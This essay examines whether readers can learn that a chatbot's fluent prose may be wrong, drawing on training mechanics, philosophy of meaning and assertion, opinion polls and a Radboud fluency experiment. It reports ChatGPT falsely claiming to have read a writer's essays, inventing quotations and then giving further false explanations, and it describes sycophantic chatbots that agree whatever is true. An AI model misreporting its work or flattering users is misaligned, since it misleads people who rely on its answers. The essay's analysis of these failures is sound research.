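# Whether people can learn that a language model's fluent output may be unreliable

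## What fluency, meaning and reliability are, and how trust is measured

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write grammatical, orderly prose on almost any subject. Much of it is true, but some is false, and the false parts usually read as well as the true ones. Engineers use the word *hallucination* for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model may invent a court case and give it a plausible name, a year and a page number.

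Readers tend to take good wording as a sign that a claim is well supported. The question is whether they can learn to stop doing so with machine text and use other signs to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Philosophers, psychologists, teachers and courts have all addressed this question, but they often use the same words for different things, so it helps to define a few terms.

*Fluency* means how well-formed, natural and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. *Reliability* is the share of a model's answers to a given kind of question that are correct. Psychologists also use the term *processing fluency* for how easily a reader takes in a statement. Statements that are easier to take in tend to feel truer.

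### Why the wording stays good when the facts go wrong

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The program takes in everything so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

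P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

No factor in that product represents whether the text is true. A true continuation gets a high probability only to the extent that training has made it likely.

In the first stage of training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The model learns from thousands of pages about museums, shops and libraries that an hour of the day follows the words "The museum closes at". But the closing time of one small museum may appear on only a single page, or on none. The model therefore completes the sentence with an hour even when it has had little or no chance to learn the correct one.

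In the second stage, people rate the model's answers. A rater typically sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and developers then make answers of that sort more probable. This teaches accuracy where raters spot the errors. But a rater notices clumsy wording at once and has to look up a fact such as a museum's closing time, so the ratings improve the prose more than the accuracy. Training that rewards a guess over leaving a question unanswered also favors fluency over accuracy. Developers also train current models on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Accuracy has risen steeply on those problems, but they don't include questions such as when a museum closes.

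Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces hallucinations to next-word prediction, gaps in the training text and weak checks on the output. Shao says web search and internal filters reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fool's article as fact. The article claimed that microscopic bees were powering computers. Reliability also varies by subject. Shao cites a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinations when the questions concerned science with a broad, settled consensus. That fits the museum example, since the likely continuation is more often true when there is plenty of sound text on a subject. On obscure subjects, accuracy drops but the prose does not get visibly worse.

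In people, fluency and reliability usually go together, because the same years of practice teach both. Someone who can write three clear paragraphs on the taxation of pensions has generally spent time with pension law, while someone who hasn't will be vague or misuse the terms. Swindlers and gifted bluffers are exceptions, but sounding knowledgeable takes them some effort. It is therefore sensible to judge a human writer's knowledge partly by the writing, and people bring this habit to chatbots.

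Shao (2025) called the persuasive power of fluent hallucinations speculative and in need of testing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a later experiment at Penn State University in which a more conversational style made false health answers more credible. Conversational style is related to fluency but is not the same thing.

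### What a sentence says and what a hearer infers

A visitor asks the clerk at a museum desk about opening hours, and the clerk says, "The museum closes at six." The *semantic content* of his sentence is what it says by the ordinary meaning of its words. Here it concerns only the museum and a time of day. The visitor also concludes that the clerk has grounds for what he said, such as working there, having seen the sign or having locked up yesterday. This is *pragmatic content*, what a hearer infers from the fact that somebody said the sentence.

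The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how such inferences work. He held that conversation is cooperative and that people expect one another to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quality, speakers should try to make their contribution true, which means not saying what they believe to be false and following a second rule, "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." The visitor assumes, without noticing it, that the clerk is being cooperative, and infers that he has evidence for the hour he names.

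A simple test separates the two kinds of content. Suppose the clerk says, "The museum closes at six, but I have no idea when it closes." The sentence doesn't contradict itself, since the museum could close at six without the clerk knowing it. It is still a bizarre thing to say, because the first half leads the visitor to expect that the clerk has grounds for it, and the clerk then denies having any.

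When the same five words appear on a screen as a chatbot's answer, the reader draws the second inference as readily as the first. But a chatbot can name an hour by stringing together likely tokens, without relying on anything like a sign or a key. The clerk has a reason to keep quiet when he doesn't know, since he would look a fool or lose his job, but that reason has no obvious counterpart in the program. Philosophers disagree about whether the machine's sentence even has semantic content. The pragmatic half matters more for the reader's practical problem, because she assumes the answer rests on evidence and can't tell from the wording whether it does.

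### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

Suppose a reader gives each of a model's answers a probability of being right. She is well *calibrated* if, among the answers to which she gives 80%, about 80% are right, and likewise at every other level:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

A cruder version compares a reader's average confidence with the model's accuracy. A reader whose confidence averages 95% in a model that is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 15 points.

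*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The two can come apart completely. A reader who knows that a model is right 80% of the time, and gives every single answer 80%, has perfect calibration and a discrimination score of 0.5. She knows the model's record and nothing about the answer in front of her. Another reader gives every right answer 55% and every wrong one 50%. His discrimination is perfect and his calibration poor. (Researchers apply both measures to a model's own confidence as well.)

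Benefit or harm comes from which of the model's answers a reader accepts, not from her confidence itself. *Over-reliance* is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and three readers decide which answers to accept. Reader A accepts all of them. Reader B has heard that chatbots make things up and rejects 25 answers without knowing which are wrong. On average, 80% of those rejected answers are right, the same share as in the full set, so Reader B loses 20 right answers and catches 5 wrong ones. Reader C rejects 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong and 5 are right.

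| Reader | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| B (on average) | 60 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 90 |

Only C has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the 80 answers she accepts, 75 are right, or about 94%. B is warier than A, but 60 of the 75 answers B accepts are right, which is 80%, the same share A gets by accepting every answer. If acceptance counts as high confidence and rejection as low, C's discrimination score is about 0.84, and A and B both score 0.5.

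An experimenter who showed people a warning and then counted only over-reliance could easily miss this. B accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers and A accepts all 20, so the experimenter would conclude that the warning had worked. To find out whether people have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, the experimenter also has to count the right answers they rejected.

A reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones does best either to accept every answer or to reject every answer, depending on how harmful errors are. Let L be the harm from accepting a wrong answer and c the loss from discarding a right one. B does better than A when 5L is greater than 20c, that is, when L is more than four times c. But in that case rejecting all 100 answers is better still, since it avoids 20 errors and loses 80 right answers, which is the same ratio. B does worse relative to A when the model is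 more accurate. If the model is right on 98 answers in 100, rejecting 25 at random discards an average of 24.5 right answers and only half a wrong one.

The table doesn't show how C does it. She may know the subject, notice that two statements in an answer contradict each other, or look things up. Looking everything up would work for many questions, but it would take the time the chatbot was meant to save.

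### Believing that chatbots err

"Grasping" that fluent output may be unreliable can mean agreeing, when asked, that chatbots make mistakes, or it can mean acting on that belief answer by answer, relying on the sound ones and holding back on the others. People can do the first without the second. Reader B believes that chatbots make mistakes. Reader A may believe it too, and even know how often they do, yet still accept every answer, because each one is four times as likely to be right as wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, she has every reason to do so.

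Most Americans already believe that AI output may be unreliable. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults how much of the time they think they can trust information generated by AI. Of these, 27% answered "hardly ever", 49% "only some of the time", 18% "most of the time" and 3% "almost all of the time", largely the same as a year before. Despite this doubt, the share who had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% over that year.

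The 76% in the first two groups may not be a measure of understanding. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the accurate reply is "most of the time", which under a fifth of the sample gave. Some of the others may be asking AI harder questions, using worse tools, or just expressing dislike. Neither this poll nor others like it include a figure for AI's actual accuracy, so the trust they report can't be compared with it.

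Question wording also affects the results a lot. About a week after Quinnipiac's fieldwork, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trust AI to provide accurate information, and 47% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 45% said not much or not at all. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025, 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some. NORC's "some trust" counts as trust, while Quinnipiac counts "only some of the time" as distrust, so the same person could easily give both answers. In AP-NORC's July and August survey (2026), 49% were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results is reliable and factual. Trust can be even lower outside the United States. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026 found that a fifth of respondents across the countries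 surveyed trust chatbots' answers, and only 6% do in Britain.

Much of this doubt comes from people with little experience of AI. NORC found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives trust it some or a lot, compared with 20% of those who never use it in their personal lives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of people who said they know hardly anything about AI would hardly ever trust it, compared with 25% of those who said they know a great deal. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), reports that about half use no chatbot and that majorities of these non-users give possible inaccuracy as a reason. Someone who stays away for that reason rejects all 100 answers, which avoids over-reliance but teaches them nothing about which answers are wrong.

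People who often encounter chatbot errors seem to trust chatbots less. In an undated British survey, YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 23% of people who use AI to find facts said they encounter hallucinations very or fairly often. Of that group, 21% rated chatbots at six or more out of ten as a source of factual information, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never encounter hallucinations. Another 17% of people who use AI to find facts had never noticed a hallucination. They may have asked easy questions and got correct answers, or they may have believed false ones, and a questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two.

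People's reports of how they act on their doubts are harder to interpret. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll that included 1,163 users of language models, found that 66% cross-check answers against other sources and 73% follow AI recommendations at least sometimes. These figures need not conflict, since Reader C follows 80 recommendations in 100. How often people check is more informative. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 15% said they always check AI answers against another source, and 18% said they do so most of the time. Among daily users, 34% said they always check. All these figures are self-reported, and people probably overstate a habit they think well of.

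A Pew survey from August 2026 comes close to asking about single answers. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. The newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports from the same survey that 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true when they get news from a chatbot, 36% find it difficult, and 34% are not sure.

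## Whether a chatbot's sentence means or asserts anything

A user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which city is Spain's capital, and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Most people would call that a true English sentence, but some philosophers of language would not. On their theories, the string of letters has no meaning until a reader gives it one, so by itself it is neither true nor false. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, borrow the example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Nobody doubts that Madrid is Spain's capital, so the only dispute is whether the chatbot's sentence is itself meaningful and true.

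Even if the sentence has its ordinary meaning, perhaps nobody asserts it. To *assert* something is to say it in a way that makes the speaker answerable for its truth. An actor who says "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on stage says something meaningful without vouching for it. The clerk at the museum desk does vouch for the closing time he gives, which is partly why visitors rely on him.

### Meaning as something a speaker intends

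In 1957 Paul Grice, who also formulated the maxims of conversation, explained what a speaker means in terms of the effect she intends to have on her hearer, which she expects to achieve partly because the hearer recognizes that intention. Later philosophers applied the idea to single words. English has two words spelled "racket", one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment, and on the standard view the speaker's intention determines which she has used. If intentions turn sounds and marks into words, a program without intentions doesn't produce words.

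The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a well-known argument of this kind about language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as finding the communicative intent that goes with it, which is what a person uses the expression to get across. A model trained only on text is trained on expressions but never on intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intent goes with which expression. They argue that it cannot learn conventional meaning either, the part of a sentence's meaning that stays the same across all its uses.

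They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it detects statistical patterns extremely well and learns to predict B's replies. Later it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well accept the reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help her because it has no way to connect the word "stick" to a stick.

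In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts the messages between two people, A and B, learns their patterns without knowing what they mean, and then replies to A in B's place. The octopus would correctly answer a question about the capital of Spain, provided A and B had discussed it often enough. On Bender and Koller's account, the user who reads Claude's answer is in A's position and supplies the meaning herself.

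Bender and Koller also used the story to predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, and developers train many of them on images and sound as well as text. The argument can therefore no longer rely on bad answers and has to rest on the definition of meaning, under which even an excellent answer means nothing if there is no intent behind it.

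Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them. A common argument against models having intentions is that a model only converts text into numbers and numbers into text, and no step in that process intends anything. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that no step in the firing of neurons intends anything either, yet people have intentions. This reply refutes that argument, but it doesn't show that Claude intends anything.

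Stone and Stojnić give a better reason for doubt. Developers tune a chatbot to produce text that human raters would prefer, which need not favor any particular message. Suppose a user asks which of two claims is right, P or Q, and says he thinks it is P. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right. Such a chatbot is tuned to produce the word "yes" whatever it conveys in context, which is very different from intending to tell someone something.

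### Meaning as something words already have

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from the observation that a person can talk about something while knowing very little about it. In their example, Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His message is a false claim about Peano, even though the one substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

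Suppose that some ants, wandering across the sand, happen to trace the same words. The ants have said nothing about anyone. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference between him and the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the name, which Luke got from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. On this view, which philosophers call *externalism*, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. The view also covers someone who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false about beeches, because she uses the word to refer to the trees that experts call beeches.

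This weakens the octopus argument. A model's training text consists only of strings, but people wrote them, and their use of "Madrid" traces back to the city. Claude can refer to Madrid without having been there, just as Luke can refer to Peano without having met him.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Luke belongs to a community of speakers and the ants do not, and it is hard to say which a language model resembles more. Belonging to the community might require at least a minimal, unspoken intention to use names as other people do, which even small children have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend their argument against the externalist reply.

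Stone and Stojnić try to do without the intention altogether. They set out the dispute as three statements that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Bender and Koller deny that a language model's output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever think that it is meaningful and that ChatGPT has intentions, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning depends on intentions, whether the words come from a person or a chatbot.

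Stone and Stojnić first ask whether Claude's answer consists of English words. They hold that a speaker uses a given word when her mind selects an item from its store of words and that item has a history leading back to the word's origin. The shape of the letters can't settle the question, since a wave could leave the letters of "Spain" on a beach. Slips of the tongue suggest that intention can't settle it either, since someone who means to say "tennis racket" and says "tennis bat" has used the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić find a counterpart to their account in language models. A model represents each occurrence of "racket" as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Training pushes the occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction and those near "din" and "banging" in another, until the model has in effect two separate words, one or the other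 of which is active when it writes "racket".

The next step in the argument is that a word keeps its conventional meaning whatever the speaker intends. A quiz contestant who intends to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false and loses the point. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose output counts as a chess move although the program forms no intention to follow the rules.

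Words such as "she" and "that" refer to different things on different occasions, so something further must determine what they refer to each time. The usual theory is that the speaker's intention does. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language do, and cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it odd and take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan. If they were working out what the speaker intended, they would settle on Thatcher at once.

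The Madrid sentence contains no such words, so it needs only the less controversial parts of the argument. Someone who thinks meaning depends on a speaker's intentions could still object that slips of the tongue prove little, because the quiz contestant has a lifetime of intended speech behind her and Claude has none. But a chess program has no such past, and people still count its moves as moves. Programmers usually write the rules of chess into a chess program, while Claude learned English from examples. It is hard to see why that difference should matter to meaning, since children learn English from examples too.

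Stone and Stojnić's account also fits better with how people criticize chatbots. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays, assured her that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the texts. Calling those statements false treats them as meaningful. Someone who thinks they were meaningless has to say that ChatGPT produced strings that readers tend to interpret as false statements, which is possible but clumsy. Guinzburg would have needed to do the same checking either way.

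### Whether anybody stands behind the sentence

Even if Claude's sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the user still doesn't know whether anyone has vouched for it. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that ChatGPT produces bullshit rather than vouching for what it says, a term it takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to. Frankfurt's own definition, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, includes that attempt. A program without intentions can't attempt anything, so the soft version is easier to defend for chatbots.

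Bullshit in this sense can be true. If Hicks and colleagues are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is bullshit when Claude writes it, and so is an invented court case. The label describes the source, so it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is true. A user who learned only this would, like Reader B, reject answers without knowing which were wrong.

There is also evidence that models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two models of the LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along that pattern, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers have urged caution about such findings, and a model that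 registers truth in an experiment may still write an answer that doesn't depend on it. Hicks and colleagues could also reply that registering the truth is different from caring about it. Still, some supporters of the bullshit argument seem to go too far when they claim that nothing inside a chatbot corresponds to truth.

Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT makes assertions just as people do. Williams and Bayne don't go that far, but they give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, people use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to shift between stating facts, telling stories and asking questions, and users object to a falsehood in a factual answer but not in a story. Third, when a user challenges an answer, a chatbot usually defends it, explains it or takes it back, as someone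 who had asserted it would.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept part of this but conclude that current language models cannot assert. They argue that anything that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs the right function, so that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is supposed to be true in roughly the way a thermometer's reading is supposed to be accurate.

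The sanctioning test is harder for a chatbot to meet. As Williams and Bayne explain it, people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often Claude is right, and developers use people's ratings to change how a model behaves. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a model is worse off when people stop believing it. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The complaints improve its readings, but nobody would say that they punished the thermometer or that it had been asserting the temperature.

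The argument depends on treating assertion as a practice with rules and penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that make norms essential to assertion from those that do not, and a philosopher who holds the second kind of theory could simply ask whether Claude has anything like a belief to express. Williams and Bayne instead attack the all-or-nothing conclusion. A toddler asked what she did today answers "zoo!" She only partly understands the words, and losing credibility would not be bad for her in any robust sense, yet she is plainly doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and put chatbots in the same category, though they don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers.

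This seems a fair description of the middle ground, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. The philosophers Green and Michel have doubted that something can be an assertion "in part, or to some degree", and their doubt has some force regarding responsibility. A parent who hears "zoo!" usually knows whether there was a trip to the zoo. Someone who asks Claude about an unfamiliar subject has no such background knowledge, so knowing that the answer was half an assertion doesn't help her much.

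Someone else might be answerable for the sentence. Some philosophers treat a chatbot as speaking for its owner, in the way that an eight-year-old sent to buy flour speaks for her father, who is responsible for the request. This works where an organization has adopted the output as its own, for example if a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. It works badly for the Madrid answer, because nobody at Anthropic chose the sentence or read it before the user did, and a company doesn't endorse everything a general chatbot will write just by offering it.

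On this account, often nobody is responsible for what an ordinary chatbot answer says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a difficulty for assigning that responsibility to the chatbot's owners. The parties to a conversation owe commitments to each other, and users cannot make sense of the exchange without attributing such commitments to the chatbot itself. Guinzburg, for example, addressed her objection about the invented quotations to ChatGPT. It answered that she was right to be frustrated and that it owed her an honest response, then gave further false explanations. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that even a chatbot capable of assertion might lack the agency and social standing to apologize. Guinzburg's case fits that argument, since expressing regret had no consequences for ChatGPT and did not make its next statements more accurate.

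In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) suggests that users engage in make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who can assert things. That may explain why the conversations feel real, but it doesn't explain why anyone should believe what the character says about the world.

### Why the usual ways of judging a source fail

People often rely on sources without settling any of these questions, and the philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether they can do the same with a chatbot. Believing what somebody says normally assumes that the speaker is competent and sincere. Magnus holds that sincerity is a match between what one says and what one believes, and that a chatbot can't be sincere because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. People would therefore have to judge its claims as they judge those on an unsigned web page, and he goes through five methods they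 use to do that.

The first is authority, which Magnus argues a chatbot cannot have because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world they talk about. This is the weakest part of his case, given the evidence of truth-tracking inside models. Many chatbots can now also search the web and draw on sources that have some authority. He is more convincing when he says that no single accuracy figure would help, since reliability varies with the program, the subject and how the user phrases the question.

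Magnus rejects the second method, plausible style, because writing like an expert is usually a sign of knowing the subject, but in chatbots it isn't. This argument requires only that the style stays equally good when the facts are wrong, so it doesn't depend on what is inside the model.

Readers can also ask whether an answer is plausible, and Magnus thinks this still works for rejecting absurd answers. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who had read the thesis's name could see that this was wrong. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a chatbot's answer, because people usually signal when they are only guessing, whereas Magnus argues that a chatbot's confident or timid wording doesn't show whether it is guessing.

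A fourth method is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A user might ask Claude for the capital of Spain, get the right answer and then ask when a small museum in Madrid closes. This is sensible with a human guide, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the user's does. It is less sensible with a chatbot, because the facts most users already know tend to be the ones that the training text covers best. Magnus found that ChatGPT could give a good account of a much-discussed argument and then a terrible one of the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. He tested a 2023 version, and newer models probably do better on that example, but training text still covers some topics much better than others.

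Finally, a reader can consult several sources. Magnus says that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once, and that a reader who also consults traditional sources has little need for the chatbot. The second point is overstated, because a reader can learn from a chatbot what to look for, and confirming an answer is often quicker than finding it.

Magnus shows that the old signs are poor evidence, but not that people still follow them. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2026) argues that research on language models and pragmatics, the study of what hearers infer beyond the literal words, still depends on theories built around human speakers. He adds that researchers tend to substitute language models for human participants and neglect how people's own behavior changes when they talk to machines. He also notes that models can take in ever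 more text while the context that two speakers share collapses. The visitor and the museum clerk share a building and a day of the week, and both know why the visitor is asking, whereas Claude may have only the typed question.

Gvoždiak cites studies in which people often couldn't tell whether a speaker was human or a machine, even when they applied pragmatic criteria. Readers of unlabelled text therefore find it hard to adjust their inferences to the speaker. Text in a chatbot window is labelled, and an experiment could test whether readers then stop assuming that the speaker has grounds for what it says. Participants would see the same false sentence, attributed to either a clerk or a chatbot, and say what grounds the speaker had and who was to blame for the mistake. A reader who blamed the company but still assumed that the chatbot had grounds would have understood only part of the problem.

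### What a user would have to grasp

For a user persuaded by Bender and Koller, a chatbot's answer becomes a claim only when she adopts it as her own, and she then needs her own grounds for it. Hicks and colleagues would tell her that the program is indifferent to whether its answers are true, even when they are. On Stone and Stojnić's view, she can take the sentence at face value and call it false when it is false. They add that even a true sentence can manipulate her, as when ChatGPT flattered Guinzburg and kept offering to do more for her.

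On Butlin and Viebahn's view, a user has to understand that a chatbot faces no consequences for being wrong, so it lacks the reason a human clerk has for keeping quiet when he doesn't know. Williams and Bayne's comparison with children suggests that she should give weight to the chatbot's record on a subject while remembering that it only partly meets the standards of an adult speaker. If an organization has adopted the chatbot's words as its own, she should find out which one, though often no organization has done so for a general chatbot.

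These lessons are about chatbots as a type of source, so they apply equally to the right answer about Madrid and to a wrong answer about the museum. A user could accept any of them and still be unable to tell which answer is right. She would need some sign that differs between right and wrong answers, and none of these theories provides one.

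## The Lord of the Rings experiment: polished wording against correct facts

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether good wording can make up for wrong facts. The participants had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, so they had some chance of noticing a mistake. They judged a conversation about the book with a chatbot whose answers were either fluent or curt, and either correct or subtly wrong. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

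It is tempting to conclude that the readers missed the errors, but the tie doesn't show that. Let R be the average rating of a conversation. The finding is that

R(fluent, wrong) = R(curt, correct)

Subtracting each side from the rating of the fluent, correct conversation gives

R(fluent, correct) − R(fluent, wrong) = R(fluent, correct) − R(curt, correct)

The left side is how much errors lower a fluent chatbot's score, and the right side is how much curtness lowers an accurate one's. The two drops are equal, but they could both be large or both be zero. On an imaginary ten-point scale, the fluent, correct conversation might score 8 and the two tied ones 6, which would mean readers took off two points for errors and two for curtness. If all three conversations scored 8, neither errors nor curtness would have made any difference.

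The university credits the tie to fluent language, which fits the first pattern better. If fluency raised the wrong answers to the level of the curt, correct ones, then the curt, wrong answers must have scored lower than both. In that case readers did give the curt chatbot some credit for being right. Their mistake was to give manner, which had no bearing on the facts, about as much weight as accuracy. (A tie in an experiment also usually means that any difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the two ratings need not be exactly equal.)

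An average rating can also hide differences between readers. Some may notice an error and rate the chatbot much lower, while others notice nothing and give it full marks. Someone who knows the story well enough to pass a quiz may still not remember the date the company left Rivendell. If the chatbot gets that date wrong, she can judge the answer by little except how it reads. Most people who consult a chatbot are in that position because they ask about things they don't know, so the Radboud readers were probably better equipped than ordinary users to catch mistakes.

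### Why easy reading can feel like truth

The proposed explanation for the result is processing fluency. People find familiar claims easier to take in, and in everyday life these claims are true more often than not, so ease becomes a rough sign of truth. But factors unrelated to truth, such as repetition or clear type, can also make a claim easy to take in.

In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed that repeating a statement makes people more confident that it is true. On three occasions, two weeks apart, they gave students 60 plausible statements and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how sure they were that each was true. Twenty statements appeared every time, and the rest were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about level. Psychologists call this the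 *truth effect*. Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of it in 2010 and estimated its size at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). This is a moderate effect, enough to change a judgment when someone is unsure but seldom enough to overturn a firm belief.

In the 1977 experiment, repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements alike. This kind of boost has little effect on discrimination, because the gap between true and false statements stays about the same, but it harms calibration by making a reader whose confidence was about right overconfident. If a chatbot's answers are all equally polished, processing fluency should make a reader too confident in all of them without making her worse at ranking them. Her ranking suffers when she compares sources that write differently. In the Radboud experiment, good wording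 was enough to put a source with errors level with one without them.

Repeating a statement changes what people remember as well as how easily they read it. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz isolated the effect of reading ease by varying only the color of the type. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily legible statements true more often, although color has no bearing on accuracy.

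In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who had shown on a separate test that they knew the correct answer. One of the statements said that the short pleated skirt Scots wear is called a sari. In a 2017 study, Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg warned people about this "truth effect" by explaining it before the rating task, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

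Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, applies this research to language models and lists the truth effect, along with excessive reliance on automation, among the weaknesses that make readers accept a model's false statements. But processing fluency may not explain the Radboud result, because curt answers are often easy to read. "Six o'clock" takes less effort to read than a courteous paragraph about a museum's opening hours, so a theory based on ease alone could predict that readers would prefer the curt answer.

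Another explanation is that readers treated eloquence as a sign of competence, as they reasonably do with people. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same words but printing half the copies in pale gray. If readers trusted the gray copies less, ease of reading would be affecting their trust. If they trusted both equally but still preferred eloquent answers to curt ones, they would be inferring what the chatbot knows from how it writes.

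Someone who believes that good writing shows knowledge may change her mind if she is told why this doesn't hold for language models. But a feeling of ease arises whether or not she believes it means anything, so she would have to notice and discount it each time. The 2017 experiment suggests that people can do this only partly.

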